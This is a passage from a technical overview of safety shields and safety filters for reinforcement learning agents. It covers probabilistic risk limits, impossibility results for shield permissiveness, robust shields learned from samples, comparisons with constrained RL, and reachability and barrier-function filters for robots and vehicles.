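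A shield can support some liveness properties in the same way, by removing actions that would put the goal out of reach. Suppose the drone's battery lasts ten moves and the drone can recharge at the depot. The cell (3,3), north of the building, is four safe moves from the depot and four from the customer. A shield for "eventually delivers" would block any move that would leave the drone in that cell with fewer than four moves of charge.

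However, this shield alone does not ensure a delivery, because the drone could shuttle between the depot and the next cell forever, recharging each time. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that an additional assumption about the agent can provide this guarantee. For example, suppose the agent always gives each permitted action at least some fixed probability q > 0. If a delivery is always possible within n moves, the drone has at least a qⁿ chance of making one in any n moves. The chance that it hasn't delivered after m periods of n moves is at most (1 − qⁿ)ᵐ, which approaches zero as m grows. An agent that stops exploring after training may no longer satisfy this assumption.

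Without an assumption of this kind, the shield must at some point force the agent towards the goal, possibly just before the agent would have gone there anyway. Ehlers and colleagues prove that no choice of moment avoids this problem. They consider a finite-state controller that must give a signal infinitely often. To meet the requirement on every run, it must give the first signal within some number of steps, b. It therefore rules out waiting b + 1 steps before each signal, which would also meet the requirement. The same argument applies to every such controller, so none permits all acceptable behaviour. *On the relation between reactive synthesis and supervisory control of non-terminating processes* (Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar, 2019) notes that supervisory control has the same limit once runs can go on forever. In practice, designers can set a deadline, or assign penalties to interventions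 and violations and let the shield balance them.

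## What can be guaranteed when the environment is random or partly unknown?

A shield that blocks every action that could make a violation unavoidable, however small the chance, restricts the water tank only slightly. It is much more restrictive when every useful action carries some risk. If gusts could push the drone into a building on every route, such a shield would never let it reach the customer. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tested such a shield on a small grid with slippery cells. It permitted only 2 per cent of the choices made by an agent that had learned to pursue reward alone.

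A designer can instead set a limit on risk, meaning the probability that a run violates the specification. The shield then needs the transition probabilities, which were not needed in the game against a hostile environment. It usually needs a time limit as well, because small risks accumulate. A drone that crashes on one flight in 1,000 will almost certainly crash eventually. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore limits the risk over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, which might be the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

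### The lowest risk still attainable

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, judge an action by the risk that remains if the system takes it and then behaves as safely as possible. Let x(s, h) be the lowest attainable risk from state s with h steps left. It equals 1 if s is unsafe. For any other state, x(s, 0) = 0, and for h ≥ 1:

x(s, h) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, h − 1)

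P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The sum covers all possible next states, and its value for a given action is that action's risk. An algorithm computes these values for one step, then two, and so on up to the horizon. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

On the drone's original map, the windy move east from (2,1) has a risk of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, because a drone that reaches (3,1) can avoid any further risk. A shield with a limit of 0.1 permits the move, and one with a limit of 0.05 blocks it.

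*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses this fixed limit. Jansen and colleagues instead use a relative rule, called a δ-shield. It permits an action if δ times the action's risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action available, where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The shield permits only the safest actions at δ = 1 and every action at δ = 0.

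Each rule has a drawback. With a fixed limit, the system can by chance reach a state where no action is permitted, so the shield needs a fallback, such as the least risky action. A δ-shield always permits at least one action, but it can be too lax in dangerous states and too strict in safe ones. If the safest action has a risk of 0.5, a δ-shield with δ = 0.5 permits an action that is certain to fail. If the safest action has no risk, as is the case everywhere on the drone's map, the shield blocks every risky action for any δ above 0.

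Jansen and colleagues tested the δ-shield on Pac-Man, with the rule that no ghost may catch the player. They estimated how the ghosts move by observing them in small mazes. Leaving the dots out of the safety model reduced the classic maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². Even with a horizon of ten steps, computing the shield for the largest maze took about six hours on a single processor core.

Across 300 training games, the shield raised the share of wins from 4 to 84 per cent in a small maze with one ghost, and from 4 to 40 per cent with two. With three ghosts it rose only from 1 to 7 per cent, and with four the agent never won, with or without the shield. The researchers explain that ten steps of lookahead are too few to keep several ghosts from encircling the player. Another cause may be that, to save time, they calculated the risk from each ghost separately. For each ghost they assumed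 the player would take the best escape from it, but that escape may lead to another ghost.

### How permitted risks add up

Both rules evaluate each action assuming that the system will behave as safely as possible afterwards, but a learning agent may not. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with four steps and a risk limit of 0.1. At each step the agent chooses between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which causes a failure with probability 0.1. The shield permits B at the first step because the agent could choose A from then on. If the agent survives, the shield permits B at each later step for the same reason. An agent that always chooses B therefore exceeds the risk limit, failing with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

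The shield could permit B only if the agent has not already taken it. The overview rejects this rule because it restricts an agent for past risks that did no harm. An agent that has survived three risky steps does face a risk of only 0.1 on the next one. But an operator whose 1,000 drones each attempt all four steps should expect to lose about 344 of them, not 100. A limit on the risk of a whole mission has to count risks from the start, including those that did no harm.

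Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can violate the specification with high probability. They also consider judging each action by the risk that would follow if all later choices were the worst possible. That would give a guarantee, but it could leave some states with no permitted action and might restrict the agent too much.

### Why no shield is both safe and fully permissive

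Heck and colleagues asked whether a better rule could avoid this trade-off. They call a policy safe if its total risk, measured from the start, is within the limit. An ideal shield would make every policy safe and leave already safe policies unchanged. When the limit is zero, the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues do both. Heck and colleagues proved that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can do both in some MDPs.

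Their proof needs only five states. Suppose the wind carries a drone to a northern or a southern site with equal probability, and the limit on crashes is 0.5. At each site, one action is harmless and the other always causes a crash. Four policies are possible if the drone does not randomize its choices:

| Action at the northern site | Action at the southern site | Total risk | Within the limit? |
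|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | harmless | 0 | yes |
| crash | harmless | 0.5 | yes |
| harmless | crash | 0.5 | yes |
| crash | crash | 1 | no |

Suppose the drone arrives at the northern site and chooses to crash. The shield has to permit this, because the drone may be following the policy in the second row, which is safe. It also has to permit a crash at the southern site, because the drone may be following the policy in the third row, which is safe too. The shield therefore never intervenes against the policy in the fourth row, which always crashes.

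A policy's risk depends on everything it might do, but a shield observes only one run. When a drone is at a northern site, for example, the trace doesn't show what it would have done at a southern one. This doesn't matter when the risk limit is zero, because a single action with any risk of failure makes the policy unsafe.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield can still fully satisfy one of the two properties, depending on what it assumes about the branches it does not observe. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the policy acts as safely as possible on those branches. At each step, it calculates how much the chosen action raises the lowest attainable risk, multiplies that increase by the probability of having reached this point, and adds the result to a running total. It permits the action if this total plus the lowest risk attainable at the start does not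 exceed the limit.

In the four-step task, the first use of B adds 0.1 and uses up the limit. A second use would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield blocks it. If the agent does not randomize, this keeps the total risk at 0.1. The optimistic shield never changes a safe policy, but it does not make every policy safe. A crash at either of the two landing sites adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is within the limit, so the shield permits both and the total risk is 1.

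The pessimistic shield assumes that the policy behaves as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It starts from the highest possible risk and subtracts the reduction from each safer choice the policy makes. In the four-step task the highest risk is 0.344, and the agent must lower it by 0.244 before the shield will permit B. Choosing A at the first three steps lowers it by 0.073, 0.081 and 0.09, which is just enough, so the shield permits B only at the last step. At the landing sites it permits no crash. Every policy that acts through the pessimistic shield is safe, but the shield also blocks many policies that were already safe.

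### Saturated shields

Heck and colleagues use the term "saturated shields" for shields that lie between these extremes. A saturated shield makes every policy safe, and no other safe shield permits all the same policies plus another. At the landing sites, one saturated shield permits a crash in the north but not in the south, and another does the opposite. A third permits a crash with probability up to one half at each site. None of the three is more permissive than the others in every respect, so a designer has to choose which safe policies to give up. The researchers proved that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes one directly.

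They instead approach a saturated shield gradually. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and go through a log of an agent's choices. For each choice, they calculate the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield also permitted that choice. They add the choice to the shield only if that risk is within the limit. Every intermediate shield is safe, and the sequence converges towards a saturated one. The order of the log matters, because adding a useless choice early can leave too little of the risk limit for a useful one later.

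The same method can work without a log by adding choices once the shield is in use, but only between runs. Heck and colleagues proved that updating the shield after every step can break the limit. In the landing-site example, such a shield would permit a crash at whichever site the run went to, north or south, because that would be the first exception it added.

They compared these shields in four simulated environments, each with three agents and three risk limits. The table gives results for agents trained to maximize reward without regard to safety. In each cell, the first number is the resulting risk and the percentage is the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted. The additive δ-shield measures extra risk as a difference instead of a ratio.

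| Environment (risk limit) | Risk with no shield | Zero-risk shield | Additive δ-shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid (0.1) | 0.125 | 0 (2%) | 0 (2%) | 0.100 (20%) |
| Power management (0.05) | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.050 (85%) |
| Small drone map (0.2) | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.200 (66%) |
| Large drone map (0.2) | 0.912 | 0 (16%) | 0.139 (92%) | 0.200 (74%) |

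The additive δ-shield exceeded the limit in two of these four cases, where it blocked nothing. On the large drone map, it stayed within the limit and permitted more than the shield built from a log, but its construction did not guarantee that result. In many tests, it behaved either like the zero-risk shield or as if there were no shield. The pessimistic shield was overly conservative in these tests, as its definition suggests.

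The shields that added choices between runs were usually only slightly less permissive than those built from a log. Shields that used the history of the run were often more permissive than those that used only the current state. On the small drone map, using the history raised the share of permitted choices from 24 to 66 per cent. The extra computation was manageable, since even the slowest shield handled about 700 decisions per second and none needed more than 500 megabytes of additional memory. But the largest environment had only 87,000 states, and building a good shield typically took about 40,000 additions.

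### Giving the agent a risk budget

The impossibility theorem applies to shields that must work with any policy and observe only its choices on the current run. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids the problem by making the agent declare in advance how it will divide its risk between the branches.

They add a number q to each state, called the safety level, which is the highest risk the agent may still take from there. At the start, q equals the limit. With every action, the agent also assigns a safety level to each possible next state. The shield accepts the assignment if it meets two conditions:

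- The average of the next levels, weighted by their probabilities, is at most q.
- No next state has a level below the lowest risk attainable from it.

In the four-step task, the agent starts with q = 0.1. If it chooses B, the failure state must have a level of 1, because the risk there can't be lower than 1. The first condition becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q′ ≤ 0.1, where q′ is the level after surviving. The only solution is q′ = 0, so the agent must choose A from then on. If it chooses A first, it can carry the full 0.1 to the next step.

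In the landing-site example, the agent starts with q = 0.5 and has to divide it before the wind determines where the agent goes. It can assign 1 to the north and 0 to the south, or the reverse, but not 1 to both. Each of the three safe policies corresponds to a permitted assignment, and the policy that always crashes does not.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the agent can learn with this shield keeps its total risk within the limit, even over an infinite horizon. If the lowest attainable risks are exact, the best of these policies also earns as much reward as any safe policy can. In practice, an algorithm approximates these risks. The standard method, value iteration, approaches the true values from below, so stopping it early would make states look safer than they are. The researchers use a variant that also computes upper bounds.

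They tested the shield in grid worlds, a data-streaming task and a Pac-Man-like game whose safety model had more than 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every environment. Agents trained with two widely used constrained RL algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, also learned to stay within the limit but earned much less reward. However, the shielded agent has to learn how to use its budget as well as how to do its task, so the shield cannot simply be attached to a finished policy. The larger set of states and actions can also slow learning.

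### Probabilities learned from samples

All these methods assume the designer knows the transition probabilities. More often, the designer has only records of past behaviour or a simulator. The simplest approach is to use the observed frequencies as the probabilities, but a rare danger may be missing from the records. A shield built from records of 20 calm passes through the drone's windy gap would treat the gap as completely safe.

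*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with an interval that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). "Approximately" means the method gives a range instead of an exact value, and "probably" means the range contains the true value with a stated level of confidence. The method calculates each range with a standard statistical formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval. For 20 passes without a gust, the formula gives a gust probability between 0 and 17 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

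All of a shield's intervals must be correct at once, which requires much more data. If a model has 1,000 transitions, 95 per cent confidence in the whole model requires an error probability of at most 0.05/1,000 for each transition. At that level, 20 passes without a gust show only that the gust probability is below about 41 per cent. After 1,000 such passes, the bound falls to about 1 per cent.

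A robust MDP is a model with a set of possible probabilities for each action. The shield treats the problem as a game in which an adversary picks, from each set, the probabilities that make a violation most likely. The agent again divides a risk budget among the possible next states, but the average must stay within the budget even for the worst probabilities the adversary can pick.

The resulting guarantee combines a confidence level with a limit on risk. With a confidence of, say, 95 per cent, the learned sets contain the true probabilities, and the risk of a violation is then at most the chosen limit. In the other 5 per cent of cases, the data were misleading and the risk may exceed that limit. More data shrinks the sets, so the shield can permit more actions at the same confidence level.

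Samples alone cannot prove that something is impossible. A very rare gust may still be possible however many calm passes the drone records. The researchers therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. In the second case, enough samples will reveal all the possible transitions with high confidence.

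Their experiments used two versions each of the streaming task, a grid world and the Pac-Man-like game, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. Shields based on observed frequencies often earned high rewards but frequently broke the risk limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met the limit in every test where the researchers could build one. In a slippery version of the Pac-Man-like game, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. As the number of samples increased, the rewards approached those of a shield that used the true probabilities.

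These tests measured safety over 15 episodes and averaged three training runs. That is enough to reveal large violations but not to confirm that a risk is very small, so the assurance comes mainly from the proof. The method also requires samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, so the researchers collected them in a simulator. With a real drone, someone would have to fly it through the gap many times to find out how dangerous the gap is.

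Some methods learn the model while the agent is training. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, 2022) learns a probabilistic model of the environment from observed behaviour and builds a shield from it using the method of Jansen and colleagues, so it has the same problem with accumulating risks. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, 2026) assumes that the possible transitions are known and estimates their probabilities as the agent explores. This raises the questions of when to recompute the shield and how much risk to accept to improve the estimates.

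### When the system cannot observe its full state

Even with an accurate model, a shield may be unable to determine which state the system is in. Suppose the drone's sensor reports only its column. In column 2, flying east is safe from the top row but not from the middle or bottom row. A conservative shield must forbid the move until the drone's earlier actions and observations rule out the two lower rows.

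Engineers model this situation as a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the system receives observations instead of the state. A cautious shield can track every state the system might be in and permit an action only if it is safe from all of them. Even with the drone's 14 free cells, there are 2¹⁴ − 1 = 16,383 possible sets of positions to consider. Limiting the probability of a violation is harder still, because the shield has to track how likely each position is, and those likelihoods can take infinitely many values. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that computing policies for POMDPs is hard and sometimes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. It suggests settling for a shield that permits only some of the safe actions.

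Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, combined shields with deep RL in environments where rewards are rare. They found that a carefully integrated shield kept the agents safe and could also improve their learning. Because such a shield may be too conservative, they tried switching it off after the initial training. They report that the agents remained safe in tests, but nothing guarantees this without the shield.

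## What does enforcement do to learning and performance?

An agent learns from the results of its actions, so a shield that blocks or replaces some of them also changes what the agent learns. The shield can spare the agent many failed attempts, but it can also hide useful information or obscure which action earned a reward. Engineers judge whether a shield is worthwhile by comparing it with two other ways to train for safety: a fixed penalty in the reward and constrained RL.

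### Limiting the average cost

Constrained RL gives each step a cost as well as a reward and sets a limit, d, on the expected total cost. The standard model, a constrained MDP, asks for the policy that

maximizes E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and E is the average over all runs the policy can produce. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, gives later steps less weight.

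Most algorithms turn the limit into a penalty of adjustable size. They subtract λ times the cost from the reward, measure the average cost J of recent runs, and then update λ with a step size α:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J − d))

Kushwaha and colleagues describe the Lagrange multiplier, λ, as the "price" of violating the constraint. λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it.

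On the drone's original map, let a crash have a cost of 1, set the limit d to 0.05, and ignore discounting. As with a fixed crash penalty, the short route scores higher than the detour until λ reaches 22. One flight in ten crashes on the short route, so if λ starts at 0 and α is 20, each update there raises λ by 1, and the drone exceeds its limit for more than 20 updates. Once λ passes 22, the drone switches to the detour, the crash rate drops to zero, and λ falls until the short route scores higher again. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) notes that later algorithms damp such oscillations with more elaborate multiplier updates.

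The best policy within the limit chooses between the two routes by coin toss and scores 13.1 points on average. The limit cannot hold for every flight, because a single crash counts as 20 times the limit.

A shield that blocks all risk leaves only the detour, which earns 12 points. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a similar example to show that a conventional shield can miss the best policy when the requirement concerns only an average. Constrained RL suits limits on quantities such as wear or energy use, where good runs can offset a bad one, but it is a poor match for a rule that no run may break.

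### The first experiments with shields

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five small tasks. In the grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or a moving obstacle. In the driving task, a neural network had to steer a car with eight distance sensors clockwise around a block. In the Pac-Man task, the agent had to visit every cell of a maze without meeting the ghost.

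| Task | Time to compute the shield | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid | under 2 seconds | negative rewards, even with a large penalty | no negative rewards, faster learning |
| 15 × 9 grid, moving obstacle | under 2 seconds | did not find the best path | found the best path in one of four set-ups |
| Car | 2 seconds | improved, but still crashed at the end | never crashed, learned faster |
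| Water tank | under 1 second | found the best policy | found it much sooner |
| Pac-Man, 18 × 5 maze | under 7 seconds | performed worse | cleared the maze from the first episode |

These results show that a shield need not slow learning down. They are weak evidence about how often it speeds learning up, because the tasks were small and the paper does not report how many training runs each curve represents. On the larger grid, the robot found the best path only when it submitted three ranked actions at a time and received no penalty for actions the shield corrected.

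### Why a small permitted risk helped

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports two demonstrations with delivery drones. Both used pre-shields, which give the agent a list of safe actions.

In one demonstration, a second drone shared the map, and the shield was designed as if that drone were trying to cause a collision. In results averaged over five runs, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid the other drone and collected about as much reward as the shielded one. The shielded agent had no collisions and reached that level in a fraction of the time, because it only had to learn the delivery.

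In the other demonstration, wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone off course, in a direction that depended on the cell. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and used risk limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower limits led to fewer crashes, but the agents with limits of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a limit of 0.

The zero-risk shield forced the drone to fly around a building, which lowered its final reward. The other two shields let it fly between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than the unshielded agent flew. Even a small risk limit can give the drone much more freedom. For example, a crash that takes two gusts in a row has a probability of 0.05², or 0.0025, which is far below the other two shields' limits, but a zero-risk shield must still prevent it.

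The advantage over the unshielded agent must come instead from that agent's imperfect learning in the 400,000 steps of training. A shield only removes options, so an agent that learned perfectly could never earn more with a shield than without one. The unshielded agent settled on the shortest and narrowest route, where crashes were relatively likely. The shields removed such routes from the search while leaving most of the good ones, so a shielded agent had less to learn from crashing. With much longer training, the advantage might shrink or disappear.

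### Shields against penalties and constraints

Könighofer and Bloem co-wrote both papers, so comparisons by other groups are important. The most informative ones give the competing methods the same information about safety.

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) did this for an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a drone moving in a vertical plane. The agent chose both a control command and how long to wait before the next one, with more reward for longer waits. A safety layer predicted the next state and, if that state was too close to failure, replaced the command with one from a conventional controller and shortened the wait. A constrained RL agent, trained for comparison, used the same safety test as a cost instead of an override.

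The constrained agent did worse on both counts, with average waits 21 to 52 per cent shorter and a rate of hard safety violations that reached 35 per cent in the worst case. Removing the override from the main method also shortened the waits. However, these were balancing tasks for which engineers already have good backup controllers. The formal guarantee covers a linear approximation of each system. It did not extend to a more complex drone with 12 state variables, although the method worked well there in tests.

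*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) compared all three approaches on simulated city maps. At school time, pedestrians blocked the shortest route. On one map, the simulation also forced the agent to repeat its previous move with probability 0.3, so turning away at the last moment could fail.

The basic shield checks only the next move. The new one evaluates a whole trip to the next intersection, using a learned estimate of the probability that every move along the way will be safe. Neither shield needs a model of how the environment changes. Because the learned estimate can be wrong, the longer lookahead has no formal guarantee. The table shows how much the new shield reduced violations on the map with forced repeats, averaged over ten runs.

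| Reduction in violations compared with | Estimate learned beforehand | Estimate learned during training |
|---|---|---|
| constrained RL | 99% | 80% |
| a fixed penalty | 99% | 79% |
| the one-move shield | 98% | 75% |

All the agents found a nearly optimal route on that map. On a larger map that required a long detour, the penalized agent had few violations but did not reliably learn to reach the goal. Neither did the agent with the one-move shield, but its shield was probably not the cause, because an unshielded agent that also chose one move at a time failed too. Constrained RL solved the task, but with many more violations than the new shield.

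Shields can also enforce a limit on expected cost. The method in *ProSh* gives the agent a cost budget and mixes in a safer action whenever the agent's choices would exceed it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested it on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each. The shielded agent usually stayed within the limit, while two well-known constrained algorithms, CPO and FOCOPS, often exceeded it even late in training. However, one constrained method did about as well on a running task, and another was safe and earned the highest reward on a hopping task. On the two hardest navigation tasks, the shielded agent earned less reward than CPO and FOCOPS.

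The guarantee in *ProSh* is weaker than that of a shield computed from a model. It allows the expected cost to exceed the budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the largest error in the agent's estimate of the lowest achievable cost and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, an error of 0.05 allows an excess of 10, which equals the cost limit in four of the six tasks. The evidence for the method therefore comes more from the experiments than from the theorem.

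Many such comparisons are also uneven. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) acknowledges that its shield starts with a backup controller and a known safe region, which CPO and a multiplier-based method do not have. Part of a shield's advantage comes from this extra knowledge, so an engineer without it cannot expect the same results.

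That paper also tested the trained policy without the shield. Although the shielded system had no violations by the end of training, the policy alone was still unsafe, so the shield had to stay on.

### Replacing, projecting or masking

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways to enforce the same safe region:

- **Replacement** substitutes another safe action for an unsafe one. In the main tests, this was a random safe action.
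- **Projection** substitutes the safe action closest to the agent's choice.
- **Masking** lets the agent choose only from safe actions, as a pre-shield does.

All three enforcement methods prevented every violation in tests on an inverted pendulum and a drone flying in a vertical plane. Each method was tested with five learning algorithms and ten training runs per algorithm. The unprotected agents still violated the rules after their learning had levelled off. The protected agents also started with higher rewards and learned about as fast as the unprotected ones, or faster.

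On the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least often. Projection puts the system at the edge of the safe region, where few safe actions may remain at the next step. Small rounding errors also sometimes left the projection problem with no solution, so the system needed a backup. Masking was easy to build for a short list of actions, but for continuous commands the researchers could offer the agent only a box-shaped set of safe commands, which excluded some other safe commands.

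These rankings may not hold for harder problems, because both tasks involved keeping a system near a fixed point and the drone had only six state variables. The safety result for all three methods is more general because it follows from the proof. It holds for any system with a correct model and a way to check actions against it.

### When a shield slows learning

A shield that replaces actions can slow learning by making it unclear which action earned a reward, as in the water tank example. Krasowski and colleagues compared remedies and got the best results, for both replacement and projection, by recording the agent's original choice with a penalty. On average, agents trained this way even earned more reward than unprotected ones.

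Recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement. The problem was most visible with PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from actions its current policy would choose. A random replacement may be an action the policy would almost never choose, which makes it misleading training data. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions chosen in any way, so the advice in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* to credit the executed action suits them better than it suits PPO.

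Haroon and colleagues found a similar difference on the pendulum. PPO either kept its waits near the minimum or triggered the override repeatedly, and its best average wait was about 0.09 seconds. An off-policy algorithm reached 0.397 seconds. The researchers suggest that off-policy algorithms learn better from rare, large penalties because they store and reuse past experience. Masking avoids the mismatch altogether, and the two delivery-drone demonstrations used a version of PPO that accepts a mask.

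Penalties for corrected actions do not always help, as the larger grid world showed, possibly because they teach the agent to avoid the edge of what the shield allows even when the best path runs along it. On balancing tasks, the agent should usually avoid that edge anyway. Krasowski and colleagues also warn that an agent may learn to avoid the penalty in ways that neglect its task.

A shield can also remove useful exploration, because an agent that has never entered an unsafe state may understand less about how its environment behaves. A fixed fallback such as braking gives the agent much experience with braking and little with other safe actions. Random replacements give it more varied experience. Other remedies are to choose a replacement similar to the original action or to let the agent rank several actions. A designer can also loosen the risk limit as the agent becomes more competent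 and tighten it again if the agent approaches danger. But loosening the limit changes the environment the agent is learning in, so the convergence argument for fixed shields no longer applies directly.

### Why shields are still little used

Despite these results, shields remain uncommon in RL practice. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) blame a lack of software and the skill needed to build models. They know of only one tool, Tempest, that computes shields for probabilistic environments. Most RL researchers work in Python, but Tempest ran from the command line and produced a lookup table, so users had to write their own code to read the table and connect it to the learning algorithm.

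TempestPy is a new Python library for shielding RL agents. The user supplies a model, a safety rule and a risk limit. The library calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and then applies the shield through a standard interface for RL environments. It supports both pre-shields and post-shields.

The user still has to write the model in the specialized language PRISM, decide which details matter for safety, and write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. An error in the model or the function could make the shield permit a dangerous action. To help people start, Pranger and Könighofer provide MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds with automatically generated models that need no translation function.

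They tested the library on two of these worlds, with five runs per setting. In one, the agent crossed tiles beside lava and had a 10 per cent chance of slipping. With shields set to risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early and had few accidents. Without a shield, it learned the task reasonably well but kept falling into the lava. In the other world, the agent had to reach its goal without being caught by an adversary patrolling a fixed route. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary reliably, while the agent with a zero-risk shield quickly learned to reach the goal.

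Even with easier software, model size remains a limit. TempestPy lists every state individually, so it only works for small state spaces. The water tank's game had 602 states, and the largest environments in the recent tests of probabilistic shields had roughly 100,000. Specialized methods can handle billions, and Jansen and colleagues reached about 10¹² in Pac-Man by treating each ghost separately. Continuous systems have no finite list of states, so their safety checks usually have to run during operation. Krasowski and colleagues note that replacement can require the least computation for these systems because it needs only one safe action, whereas masking needs a whole set.

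Most applications so far are in simulation. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that researchers began with computer games and have only recently moved to robotics and autonomous driving. Pranger and Könighofer plan to generate models automatically for a widely used robotics simulator, but for now robotics teams have to build the models themselves.

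## How are robots and vehicles kept within safe limits?

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so a shield cannot store a list of permitted actions for every state. Engineers instead use a safety filter, which receives each control command just before the machine carries it out and changes the command only as much as safety requires. The filter needs a model of how the machine moves.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards an obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². Its learned controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² for the next 0.1 seconds. In that time the car would travel 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 m and reach 10.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes another 10.2²/(2 × 5) = 10.40 m. The filter therefore allows the command only if the obstacle is at least 1.01 + 10.40 = 11.41 m away.

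If the obstacle is 11 m away, the car can safely hold its speed for the next 0.1 seconds but cannot safely accelerate. At 10 m it has to brake fully, because that is the shortest distance in which it can stop. Four common designs extend this calculation to machines with more complicated motion.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the set of states from which a machine can still avoid failure. Like the algorithm for shields, it treats control as a game against the environment. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The first steers to keep its distance, and the calculation assumes that the second steers to close the gap and can react instantly. A state is unsafe if the second aircraft can come within five miles of the first whatever the first does.

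The method gives each state a value V, which is the smallest safety margin that will occur if the controller does its best and the disturbances are as bad as possible. For the car, the margin is the distance d to the obstacle. The best response is to brake, so at speed v:

V(d, v) = d − v²/10

A negative value means that a collision is unavoidable. If a wet road could reduce the braking to 4 m/s², the value would be d − v²/8, and the car would need 12.5 m instead of 10 m to stop from 10 m/s.

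Most machines have no such simple formula, so a computer works backwards from the end of a chosen period. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, write the calculation for step k as:

V(x, k) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w), k + 1)}

Here ℓ(x) is the safety margin in state x, u is the command, w is the disturbance, and f gives the next state. At the last step, V equals ℓ. As the time steps shrink, this recursion becomes the partial differential equation that gives the method its name. The resulting filter leaves commands unchanged while V is well above zero. As V approaches zero, it applies the command that keeps V as high as possible.

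The designer needs to know the equations of motion and the limits on the disturbances. Even then, the calculation is often too large, because conventional solvers store V on a grid covering every combination of state variables. With 31 points per variable, the grid has about 920,000 points for a machine with four variables and about 8 × 10¹⁷ for a drone with twelve. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five variables.

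Robotics teams have usually computed the safe set in advance, over minutes or hours, and stored the result. Faster hardware and software can shorten this computation. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved a four-variable pursuit problem in 16 milliseconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, a robot could recompute its safe set whenever the wind or the road surface changed. But a finer grid, with 51 points per variable, took 220 milliseconds, and the amount of computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Weekly and Bayen have not yet compared a filter that recomputes its safe set with one that uses a stored set.

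Neural networks can approximate V without a grid. Feng and colleagues trained networks on problems with up to 80 variables, working backwards one block of time steps at a time. They also built a filter for a small racing car, and the physical car avoided collisions when using it. But the result is less certain, because a network may give a positive value to an unsafe state. Feng and colleagues penalize such errors more heavily during training, which makes them rarer but does not rule them out.

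### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function lets a filter check a command without solving the whole game. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in a chosen safe set and negative outside it. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h, so h can fall quickly far from the boundary but cannot fall at the boundary. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays there. With α(h) = 10h, for example, h can never fall below h(0)e^(−10t), which is positive if h(0) is.

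At each step, the filter finds the command u closest to the controller's proposal, u₀, that meets this condition:

minimize ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

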